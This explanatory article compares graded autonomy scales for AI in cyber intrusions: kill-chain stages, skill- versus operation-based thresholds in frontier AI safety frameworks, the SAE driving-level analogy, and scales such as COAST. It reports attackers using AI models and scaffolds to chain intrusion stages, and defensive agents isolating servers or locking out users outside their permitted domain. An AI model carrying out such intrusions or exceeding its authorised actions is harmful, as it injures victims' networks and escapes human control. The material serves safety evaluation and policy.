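# Graded scales of AI autonomy in cyber operations

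## What does a safety rule count when it calls an AI system a cyber hazard?

Graded scales of AI autonomy in cyber operations rank AI systems by how much of a computer intrusion they carry out without human direction. They typically run from a bottom level, where a person does everything by hand, to a top level, where the system works alone, and they loosely follow the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Some scales are meant to provide a common vocabulary for security tools. Others are meant to improve the safety rules for companies that build AI models, because many of those rules depend on a yes-or-no judgment about whether a model has a dangerous hacking ability.

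Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for firms that build the most advanced models, has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, the Forum reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Governments are concerned too. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Before anyone can judge whether a model poses this risk, they have to specify what an attack consists of and which part of it worries them.

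### The stages of an intrusion

The usual description of an attack on a network is the "kill chain", which has seven stages. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it from military targeting. The stages are roughly like those of a burglary in which a thief wants one particular ledger from a family firm's safe.

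| Attack stage | In a network | In the burglary | What it mostly takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching and choosing a target | Watching the building for a fortnight | Patience, then a decision |
| Weaponization | Packing harmful code into something deliverable | Cutting a key for the back door | Skill |
| Delivery | Getting the package to the target | Walking up dressed as a courier | A decision about the route |
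| Exploitation | Setting the code off, often through a software flaw | Turning the key | Skill |
| Installation | Leaving a way back in | Wedging a window for later nights | Persistence |
| Command and control | Opening a channel for orders | Taking instructions by phone from a partner outside | Decisions, one after another |
| Actions on objectives | Stealing or damaging data | Finding the safe, opening it, leaving with the ledger | All of these |

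The last column is a rough sorting, since every stage takes a little of everything, but practitioners' accounts support it where it matters. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), which reduces the chain to four stages (survey, delivery, breach and affect), describes the choice of delivery path as the attacker's crucial decision. Attackers persist in two ways. If the defences stop them, they probe for another weakness, and if they get in, they work to stay in, for instance by taking over a legitimate user's account. Hutchins and colleagues observed that in the most serious campaigns, a person had to operate the malware manually once it had opened a channel back to the attacker. An AI system that could choose the next move by itself would remove that need.

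A component skill is an ability that serves one part of an attack, as cutting a key serves one part of a burglary. In hacking, the standard examples are finding a software flaw and writing the code that exploits it. An end-to-end operation is the whole attack, like a burglary that runs from studying a firm to leaving with its ledger.

Hutchins and colleagues chose the word "chain" because a single deficiency interrupts the entire process, so defenders need to break only one link. It also means that an attacker who has every link but one gains a great deal from whoever supplies the missing one.

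### The hazard unit and the threshold

A safety rule's hazard unit is what it counts as the sign of danger. The rules that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members use different units. Amazon's threshold is based on component skills, and covers a model that would help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta's first cyber threshold is a whole operation, the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Its second is based on skills, finding and exploiting critical zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) before defenders can patch them. A model can reach OpenAI's highest level through either a skill or a whole operation.

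A threshold is the point at which a rating triggers a duty. Anthropic's definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, describes a capability level fixed in advance. A model that reaches it poses meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards, and the company must upgrade them. The duty can begin well before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming Astra model. That was enough for it to pause internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements,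 although nobody had shown that the model had reached that level.

A developer needs both the unit and the threshold. Without a threshold, it has test scores but no commitment to act on them. It also cannot tell its testers what to test until it has chosen a unit, and two firms that both promise to stop at "dangerous" may mean quite different things. Regulators need both too. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) recounts that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on developers of models that could pose serious threats to national security, and listed automated offensive cyber operations as one example. A developer would want to know how much of an operation a model had to automate before the order applied to it.

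A safety rule can set its threshold by training compute, risk or capability. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a weak guide to danger. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is the real concern, but the Forum judged it difficult to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds, which refer to what a model can do, have become the most common choice in cyber frameworks because capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to estimate than risk. These thresholds still leave room for judgement. Several firms ask whether a model's help to attackers is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledged that "significant" has no agreed meaning.

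### The case for counting skills

People who favour counting component skills argue first that it gives earlier warning. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reasoned that a model probably has to be able to help a human materially with each stage of an operation before it can manage the stages without one. If that is right, tests of single skills should reveal the danger before a model can carry out an operation from end to end.

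Skill tests also detect help to human attackers, which accounts for much of the recorded misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. About 69% had used the company's models to develop attack capabilities, chiefly malware, while only 6.5% had used them to move between machines inside a network. These are accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general. Still, a rule that counts only end-to-end operations excludes most of this activity. In CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), Jiwon Lim argued that AI was mainly making familiar, human-run attacks faster and cheaper, and that policymakers who planned around fully autonomous attacks would neglect the harm already under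 way.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the primary risk from advanced AI is a sharp reduction in the time, money or rare expertise needed for the stages of an attack that used to demand them. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. A model that shortens that work changes who can attack, even if it is no use for anything else. The researchers therefore looked for "bottlenecks", the stages that are hardest for attackers, and chose their tests to match. On this view, a single hard skill may matter more than a long list of easy ones.

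Defenders need the same skills as attackers. A company has to find its flaws before it can fix them, and it often hires penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with the owner's permission. NCSC noted in 2016 that attackers were already using tools built for these testers. DFRLab found that code or text useful for malicious hacking closely resembles the harmless kind, which makes it hard to block one without the other. A rule against these skills therefore flags defenders too. Developers can reduce this effect by treating users differently. Anthropic, for example, sends higher-risk cyber requests through a verification programme that lets defenders keep working. This compensates for a rule that flags too much, but it depends on telling defenders from attackers.

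A high score on a skill is also limited evidence of what would happen in a real attack. Beam's developer tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a planted piece of text. Forty challenges tested single skills and ten tested longer scenarios. The challenges were isolated from the internet and did not test persistence or operations against hardened real-world targets, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats strong results as necessary but not sufficient evidence of danger.

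### The case for counting operations

Counting end-to-end operations ties the rule more closely to harm, because victims lose money and data when attacks reach their goal, and most attacks must get through several stages to do so. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues criticised the security industry's fixation on zero-days. They pointed out that a new exploit changes only one stage of an intrusion, and that defenders who recognise the attacker's other tools can still stop it.

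Human attackers can run only so many intrusions at once, whereas, as the Frontier Model Forum observed, a fully autonomous AI system could work on many targets at once without pause. The gain in scale comes from linking the stages of an intrusion without a person. If a model excels at one stage but then needs instructions to continue, the number of people available still limits how many intrusions an attacker can run.

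The Anthropic data provide some support for this. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the score was only weakly related to the number of distinct attack techniques the account had used (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The actor they rated most dangerous, with a score of 100, had used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts had used more. That actor differed in using a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in sequence, which let the model chain the stages of an attack into a single campaign. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic designed the score to include observed or potential impact, so an actor who broke into government systems was bound to rank high. It still shows that counting techniques is a poor way to find such an actor.

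If a rule counts operations, it is also unclear whether to attribute them to the model alone or to the full system it runs in. Component skills belong more plausibly to the model alone. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the real unit of cyber risk is the full system, meaning the model with its scaffold, tools and autonomy, and warns that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. Anyone who counts operations therefore has to decide which scaffold to test the model in.

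A rule that counts only complete attacks will miss a model that can perform just one step, however many attacks that step makes possible. This gap is widest for the attackers who need the least help. Most developers' thresholds concern low-skilled users, and the Frontier Model Forum noted that the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Such a group can plan an attack and persist with it unaided. If it lacks only a zero-day, a model that can find one and do nothing else is enough to complete the attack chain.

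Counting skills and counting operations can give different impressions of the same model. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model. It solved expert-level capture-the-flag challenges 73% of the time and was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened and actively defended environment. Someone counting skills would readily have called the model dangerous, while the judgment of someone counting operations would have depended on the operation and the target.

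### From a line to a scale

Whichever unit a developer picks, the threshold it sets is usually binary. Just Security reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in February 2026 that 5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the High cyber level. Under a single threshold, the duties that apply to a model depend only on which side it falls, even if it is nearly identical to a model on the other side or very different from one on the same side.

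Graded scales are a response to the bluntness of a single line. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) objected to the loose use of "autonomous" for security tools and proposed six levels, from no tools to full autonomy, with most real systems of the time in the middle. *COAST*, from the Dutch security firm Securify, also has six levels, and sorts tools by who decides what to do next and what prompts a human to step in. Both scales grade how work is divided between person and machine, which a list of skills leaves out.

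A safety rule involves three separate choices: what it counts, how finely it grades what it counts, and at what grade the duties begin. Adopting a graded scale settles only the second, so it leaves open the dispute over skills and operations. Similarly, a school that switches from pass-or-fail to marks out of a hundred still has to decide whether spelling counts and what mark earns a place.

Existing rules combine these choices in different ways. Microsoft's framework has four levels, from low to critical, but these mainly measure how much a model helps human attackers, not how autonomously it acts. Meta's threshold for the compromise of a corporate network is binary and applies to a whole operation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes the performance level at which a hazard becomes feasible from the expected severity of the harm, which firms use to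 decide on restrictions and extra safeguards.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a graded series of minimum floors for offensive cyber capability instead of a single threshold, but its lowest floor is binary. A model reaches it by completing a full simulated intrusion of a specified kind at least once, which no model from before 2026 had done. The reasoning is that a cutoff at a success rate of, say, 5% would have to be justified over 4% or 10%, while the difference between never and once is harder to dispute. The floor is proposed as a standard for setting and auditing thresholds, so reaching it would not by itself decide whether a developer may release the model. That decision would depend on other evidence.

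## What do driving-automation levels measure, and what carries over to hacking?

SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014, in a standard called J3016. SAE took five of the six levels largely from a scale by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added full automation at the top. It wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization.

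The levels describe how a human and the system divide the "dynamic driving task", SAE's term for the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. A system's level depends on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something fails, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

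| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
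| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0, because it acts only for a moment and the driver's job stays the same. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a steady distance from the car in front while the driver steers, is Level 1. If the car also keeps itself in lane, it reaches Level 2, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct mistakes at once. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching. If a Level 3 feature for traffic jams meets a crash it cannot get round, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If a driverless taxi develops a fault in the city centre it serves, it pulls over, parks and calls for help. A Level 5 system would do the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

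SAE calls the response to a failure the "fallback", and Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether it ever needs a person. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when the hard shoulder is clear, but they are still Level 3 because they need a person at other times.

The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) borrows the driving levels to grade AI in legal work and singles out this concept as crucial. Without it, a system would count as autonomous only if it were autonomous everywhere in its field.

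### Roles rather than percentages

A driving-automation level describes how a system and a person divide the tasks of driving, not how much of the journey the system drives. Suppose a Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed for 195 miles of a 200-mile trip while the driver supervises. At the end of the trip, a Level 4 parking feature drives the empty car 300 metres to a space. The Level 2 feature drove much farther, but it has the lower level because it needed a supervisor. SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would blur the division of roles.

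Measuring an operation's autonomous share, the fraction done without human direction, departs from the SAE driving standard. Designers of a cyber scale may have good reasons to use this measure, but they cannot cite the SAE standard to justify it. They also have to choose whether to count minutes, steps or decisions, a problem SAE avoided.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively identify the level, because it reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, in SAE's terms, the person who must take over. A prototype Level 4 taxi stays at Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it on the road.

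A driving-automation level applies to a feature of a car, not to the whole car, according to the opening of the list of levels in Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith. The same car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Giving an AI model a single level is like rating the whole car, because the same model may be answering one attacker's questions while running most of another's intrusion.

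SAE avoids the word "autonomous" and prefers "automation", in the dictionary sense of using machines to replace human labour. Researchers once reserved "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but people began using it for almost any automation. In law, autonomy means self-government, which doesn't describe driving systems, since even the most advanced one follows its users' commands. "Automation" is arguably the better word for hacking too.

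### An older scale for undersea machines

Automation scales are older than self-driving cars. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles remotely. Divers were reaching their limits, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone, so engineers had to decide how to divide it between people and computers.

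Eliot reprints the ten levels that go back to this work. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first, then tells the person every time (7), only if asked (8), or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

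These levels measure who chooses an action and how much control the person keeps. They work for a single decision, but an intrusion involves many. A tool might search for flaws without approval but ask for it before exploiting one, which would put the tool at two levels during the same intrusion.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this problem by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. They also observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it.

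Two hacking tools show why it helps to rate each function separately. A scanner that maps a network gathers information without help, but a person decides what to do with the results and then does it. A simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, acts without help but analyses almost nothing, and it follows a fixed rule where a person would make a decision. Averaging the ratings for the four functions might give both tools the same score, even though the scanner saves its user a day of searching while the worm keeps spreading unattended.

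*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a five-level scale for security work that keeps only deciding and acting, and it sets the level for each action instead of each tool. Under this scale, an AI system may run exploits against an isolated copy of a network within limits that a person set in advance, but a person has to approve each action against live systems.

### Criticisms of the driving levels

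A common complaint about the levels is that a single number leaves out too much. SAE International concedes that the division of roles and the conditions of use are independent, and that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed, enclosed route, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far better technology. SAE addresses this by reporting the level together with the design domain, a pair it calls a "usage specification". This works well enough among engineers, but the number is much easier to remember than the domain.

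The shuttles also show why the levels make a poor ranking. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy*, from a campaign for public education about automated vehicles, cautions that a higher level does not necessarily mean a safer car, and attributes much of the public's confusion to levels that reflect an engineer's view rather than a driver's. SAE agrees that the levels are categories and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. This is only partly convincing, because SAE itself numbered the levels from 0 to 5, gave the machine more to do at almost every step, and calls Levels 3 to 5 the "higher" ones. Carmakers' marketing also treats the levels as a ranking. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* objects to labels such as "Level 2 plus", which appeal only to customers who assume that a higher level is better.

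Users have the most trouble with the middle levels. At Level 2 the car does the visible work, but the driver remains responsible for all of it. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must be ready to take over within seconds. People can easily mistake one mode for the other and do the wrong thing. Consumer Reports' *Levels of car automation* suggests that buyers need to ask only whether they are the driver or a passenger.

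Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, went further and argued that the definition of Level 3 was incomplete and that at least one important level was missing. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main change that year was a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4, but SAE did not add a level. The current edition describes cars that stop in their lane when the person ignores the alert. SAE attributes this stop to the vehicle, not the driving system, so it does not make the feature Level 4.

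More fundamentally, levels of this kind may not predict anything. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance. They were discussing the older family of automation scales, and their findings from control rooms may not apply to cars. Still, their experience is a reason not to infer risk directly from a level.

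SAE generally tells its critics that the levels have modest aims: to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law or standard covers, give engineers a framework for technical requirements, and save time in conversation. The standard imposes no requirements, and SAE warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it does not meet Level 4's definition. People who attach safety duties to a cyber scale's levels cannot use this defence, because they are treating the level as a sign of danger.

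### Where the analogy with driving fails

A per­son serves as a safety measure in a partly self-driving car. A failure at speed can kill people, so someone or something has to stop the car, and the fallback column records who. In an attack, the human is labour that the attacker would like to save. When an AI system gets stuck halfway through an intrusion, the attacker often loses little more than the attempt. A driving system that needed rescuing on 95% of its trips would be nowhere near Level 4, but a hacking system with the same failure rate, aimed at 1,000 networks, would break into about 50 of them unaided. Spies have some reason to keep a person at hand, though, because a clumsy failure can alert their target and waste a zero-day that took months to find.

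The two fields also differ over which kinds of help should count. Under SAE's definitions, when a Level 4 taxi stops in front of a large object, a remote worker may look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the taxi to proceed. The worker may also give the taxi a new path or revised goals. The taxi remains at Level 4 because the worker does not steer or brake. An attacker whose AI system needs revised goals every half hour still has to keep someone at a desk. A scale meant to measure saved labour would therefore have to count that person's advice, which a faithful copy of SAE's levels would leave out.

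Under SAE's levels, the user chooses the destination. The equivalent in hacking is choosing whom to attack and what to take, and choosing a target is part of reconnaissance. If a cyber scale followed SAE, a system that was given a company's name and a goal and did everything else could reach the top level. That may be reasonable, since a criminal can name a target in a few seconds. But picking the most vulnerable firms out of thousands takes substantial work, and a system that can also do this removes another limit on the number of attacks.

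Defenders adapt to attackers in a way that rain and traffic don't adapt to a car. They repair flaws, change passwords and look for intruders, so a system that can break into a certain kind of network this month may fail next month even if the system hasn't changed. SAE could define Level 5 by the roads that a typically skilled driver can manage, but a level defined by the networks that a typically skilled hacker can enter would be much less stable.

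Attackers can influence the data a defensive tool receives, so Ghanem makes exposure to an adversary one of five criteria for how much autonomy an action may have. The others are how severe a mistake would be, how easily someone could undo it, how urgent the decision is, and whether an independent check exists.

A carmaker also declares its system's level and design domain, and it builds Level 3 and Level 4 features so that they can't be engaged outside that domain. An attacker makes no such declaration. The company that trained the AI model may publish terms of use, but the attacker chooses the scaffold, the target and the amount of supervision, and has good reason to hide all three. Outsiders must infer the level from tests beforehand or from traces afterwards. SAE holds that no test can conclusively establish a level. This is a bigger problem for cyber evaluators because they can't ask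 the attacker for the level, as they could ask a carmaker.

### What transfers when the operator cooperates

An organisation that runs a defensive AI system wants to control it, which makes defence a much better fit for the driving model. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the operational design domain to AI agents that detect and contain attacks in a company's security centre. These agents can do serious damage by mistake, for instance by cutting off a healthy server. The company therefore declares a "Security ODD", a list of the combinations of four things that it permits: the assets involved (A), the time window (T), the sensitivity of the data (D) and the agent's response (P). In symbols,

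ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P.

The right-hand side contains every possible combination, but the company authorises only some. In the paper's example, the agent may isolate a test machine during supervised normal operation. It may not interfere with customer-facing services without two people's approval, contain threats automatically during maintenance, or revoke credentials across the whole organisation. These limits can change with circumstances. Severe signs of ransomware, together with a recent system integrity check, may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production machine that is normally off limits.

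Kang and colleagues also define three tiers. An agent in the first tier only gives advice, one in the second takes actions that it can undo quickly, and one in the third takes high-impact actions such as revoking credentials or quarantining data. Each tier carries its own obligations, and they stress that it is not a label of maturity. This avoids much of the trouble with rankings, because a higher tier means that an agent's mistakes are harder to reverse, which a company has no reason to advertise.

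SAE takes human oversight for granted when it assigns a role, whereas the paper proposes measuring it. The paper defines an intervention probability, P_int, as the chance that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time. A company would estimate it from records of how quickly staff respond, whether the override channels work and who is on call. A supervisor who fell asleep would lower P_int, but a driver who falls asleep in a Level 3 car doesn't change the car's level.

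After an incident, the same quantities help to work out how much responsibility falls on the company that deployed the agent:

L = α·O + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·S.

Here O is 1 if the action fell outside the declared domain and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the company had materially failed one of seven conditions of due care, such as keeping tamper-evident logs, and 0 otherwise. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. A higher L is a stronger reason to hold the deploying company responsible, though it is not meant as a formula for damages.

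Two invented incidents illustrate the framework. In the first, an agent mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for ransomware and isolates a critical server. The company had not told the agent about the transfer, so the action counts as outside the domain, but people could have intervened in time and the rollback worked. Most of L therefore comes from the first term. In the second, clocks drift after maintenance, a wave of failed logins looks like an attack, and the agent locks out legitimate users. A human sees the case only after the lockout, so the second term rises as well.

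Assigning tiers is difficult even with a cooperative operator. In the first incident, the agent also freezes the account that a program uses on the critical server. The paper's definitions give this kind of freeze as an example of a high-impact action, yet the paper puts the incident in the tier for reversible ones. The paper tests the framework only on these two scenarios, not in a working security centre. It also acknowledges that the driving analogy has limits in defence too: harm can spread across many customers and providers at once, the agent depends on a long chain of other firms' software, and an attacker can target the logs and safeguards.

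Penetration testers cooperate as well. Ghanem would require explicit authorisation for the target, a time limit and someone with the authority to halt the test before an AI system attacks a live target on their behalf. These requirements come close to a declared design domain. If a criminal obtained the same system, it could have the same abilities without the limits, and the testers' declaration would not describe how the criminal used it.

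## Which autonomy scales have been proposed for hacking tools, and how do they assign a level?

Most autonomy scales for hacking come from people who build, sell or hire penetration-testing tools. They need these scales because a client that permits "automated tools" on its network wants to know what it has agreed to, and a buyer wants to know how much staff time an "autonomous" product will still take. Anyone who bases a safety rule on such a scale also adopts choices its designers made for customers.

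The idea appeared earlier in cyber defence and in individual products. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) linked autonomy to trust and human oversight in the centres where companies watch for attacks. Its example was an AI assistant on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks safely. At about the same time, the developers of CAI, an open-source hacking framework, organised it by autonomy levels. One of them, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the Spanish firm Alias Robotics, reworked those levels in June 2025 and combined them with SAE's levels of driving automation.

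### Six levels and four tasks

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches ranks a tool by which of four tasks it can do autonomously: planning an attack, scanning for flaws, exploiting them, and mitigating them with countermeasures.

| Level | How the work divides | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no tools | A person works without any software | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 1, manual tools | Tools carry out commands, and a person makes every decision | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
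| 2, LLM-assisted | A language model suggests a plan, and a person carries it out | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 3, semi-automated | The system runs whole attack sequences in well-defined cases, and a person handles the rest | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 4, cybersecurity AIs | The system runs a whole security assessment with little intervention, under oversight | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5, autonomous | The system does everything, in all conditions, with nobody intervening | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

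The ticks separate the six levels into only four groups, because two pairs of levels have identical ticks. Levels 0 and 1 have none, and Mayoral-Vilches concedes that Level 0 is almost empty, since even typing a command takes a terminal. Levels 4 and 5 have all four, but a Level 4 system works under human oversight and only in certain settings, like a driverless taxi that serves one city. Mayoral-Vilches gives no method for stating those settings, so in practice only oversight separates Level 4 from Level 5, and two tools that do identical work could get different levels because somebody can stop one of them.

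"Mitigate" is an odd criterion for a scale of hacking tools. A company that pays for a security test wants its flaws fixed, but an attacker has no reason to fix them. A tool that broke into a network, found the valuable data and took it without any help would get three ticks, the same as the semi-automated tools at Level 3. The fourth tick may also be easier to get than its definition implies, because Mayoral-Vilches defines mitigating as applying countermeasures but describes CAI, his example for Level 4, as suggesting them.

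The lower levels also match the SAE driving levels only loosely. At SAE Level 2 the car steers while the person watches, but at Level 2 of this scale the software offers advice and the person does the work.

Mayoral-Vilches also borrows the distinction between automated and autonomous systems from robotics. An automated system carries out tasks set in advance, like a factory robot repeating the same weld, whereas an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers didn't program it for. He therefore puts ordinary vulnerability scanners and scripted exploits near the bottom of his scale, however much labour they save. But a system can be adaptable and still need human approval before it acts. The lower levels differ mostly in adaptability, while levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in oversight.

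### The dispute over XBOW

XBOW, an AI penetration tester from a company of the same name, shows how much can depend on that step. In June 2025 it topped the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems. By August it led the global ranking, as Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne*. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the product as fully autonomous and needing no human input, but also reports that the company's security staff reviewed its nearly 1,060 findings before submitting them.

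Mayoral-Vilches argues that this human review rules out Level 5 for XBOW, because a person who can veto the system's output at any point is part of the decision, even if the review comes well after the work. XBOW also had automated "validators" that rechecked each finding, but he treats these as scripted tests that cannot judge a novel case. He places XBOW at Levels 3 to 4, which conflicts with his rule that required human clicks limit a system to Level 3. Since HackerOne's policy required the review, XBOW should be at Level 3 under that rule.

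The review is weak evidence about the tool's hacking ability because XBOW's staff read each report only after the tool had found the flaw and usually shown that it was real. A criminal would not submit a report, so would not need the review. Mayoral-Vilches sees the review as a filter for mistakes, while XBOW attributes it to HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Knowing how many findings the staff rejected would help settle which explanation is right, but XBOW did not give a number.

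XBOW reported that 208 of the submissions duplicated earlier reports and another 245 were classed as informative or not applicable. It says many of the informative ones concerned types of flaw that a programme excluded. Even so, these figures do not fit its statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem. Buyers have reason to be careful with levels that vendors assign to their own tools.

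XBOW's staff also helped at the start by working through each programme's rules on which systems outsiders could test, which a criminal would also skip. A criminal would find it more useful to pick the most promising of hundreds of thousands of possible targets, and XBOW had built a scoring system for that.

Mayoral-Vilches also objects that people wrote XBOW's prompts, built its tools and shaped its decision logic. That objection would apply to all software, since people design all of it, and SAE does not lower a self-driving taxi's level just because engineers built it. A grade should depend on the help that people give while the system is working.

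*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) repeats his placement of current systems, although newer systems have since replaced the ones he placed. It also reports that plain coding agents with the best models solve 92.3% of the 104 challenges in XBOW's benchmark. A system can become much better at hacking and stay at the same level as long as somebody reviews its output.

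### COAST and the next decision

Securify designed COAST, the Cybersecurity Operations Autonomy Scale for Tooling, to work for every kind of security job. It grades decisions and human involvement rather than tasks, because jobs such as malware analysis and network penetration testing have few tasks in common. Securify published version 1.0 as a white paper that anyone may use and adapt.

| Level | Who decides the next step | What the system does without asking |
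|---|---|---|
| CL0 | A person, every time | One fixed operation per command |
| CL1 | Rules that a person wrote beforehand | One kind of operation, repeated on new items it finds within the permitted scope |
| CL2 | Rules that a person wrote beforehand | Several kinds of operation in sequence, each using the results of the last |
| CL3 | The system | Chooses among the tools it has, but needs approval for high-impact actions |
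| CL4 | The system | Also makes new tools that act on the target, but needs approval for high-impact actions |
| CL5 | The system | Everything, within a goal and scope that a person set at the start |

The system's own reasoning starts at CL3. Below that, a person has written every rule in advance, even if nobody is watching when the tool applies them. A worm that scans for vulnerable machines and breaks into them would therefore rank no higher than CL2, even though it needs no help once released. COAST and Mayoral-Vilches both give little credit for work that follows a script.

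A CL3 system may write code only for its own internal use, for instance to sort its findings or choose settings for a program it already has. A CL4 system may also write code that acts on the target when its existing tools are not enough. A client can therefore inspect the tools a CL3 system will use on the target before the test starts, but nobody can list in advance the tools that a CL4 system will write.

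Moving from CL4 to CL5 removes the need for approval. The top of the scale therefore combines inventing tools with acting without permission, though a system can do one without the other. A system that chooses freely among its existing tools, never makes a new one and never asks for approval lacks the extra ability that defines CL4 but meets CL5's condition on approval. It would seem to belong at CL5, above a more inventive system that sometimes asks. The level can also depend on which actions the developer classes as high-impact, because the system asks for approval less often when fewer actions are in that category.

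Securify rates auditability and data handling separately from autonomy. Audit levels, from AL0 to AL3, describe how fully someone could reconstruct the system's reasoning and actions afterwards. They apply from CL3 upwards, where the system generates reasoning that is lost unless someone logs it. Data handling levels, from DH0 to DH2, limit where a tool may process sensitive information. They apply at every autonomy level, since even a CL1 tool can send a client's data to an outside service. A full rating is written as "COAST 1.0: CL4, AL2, DH1".

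The most useful idea in COAST for a safety rule is the difference between a tool's capability level and its operational level. The capability level is the most autonomy the tool can exercise, and the operational level is the autonomy it is given on a particular job. A CL5 tool operates at CL4 if its users turn on approvals for high-impact actions. Vendors state the capability level, testers record the operational level, and clients set a ceiling on the operational level. The ceiling can vary within a job. For example, a client might let a tool collect public information freely but require approvals once it starts to interact with live machines.

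This pair of levels would have made the argument over XBOW much less heated. The company could have claimed a high capability level while its critics pointed to the human review in its actual use, and both could have been right. Regulators writing a rule about misuse have to start from the capability level, because a criminal can ignore the limits a client sets.

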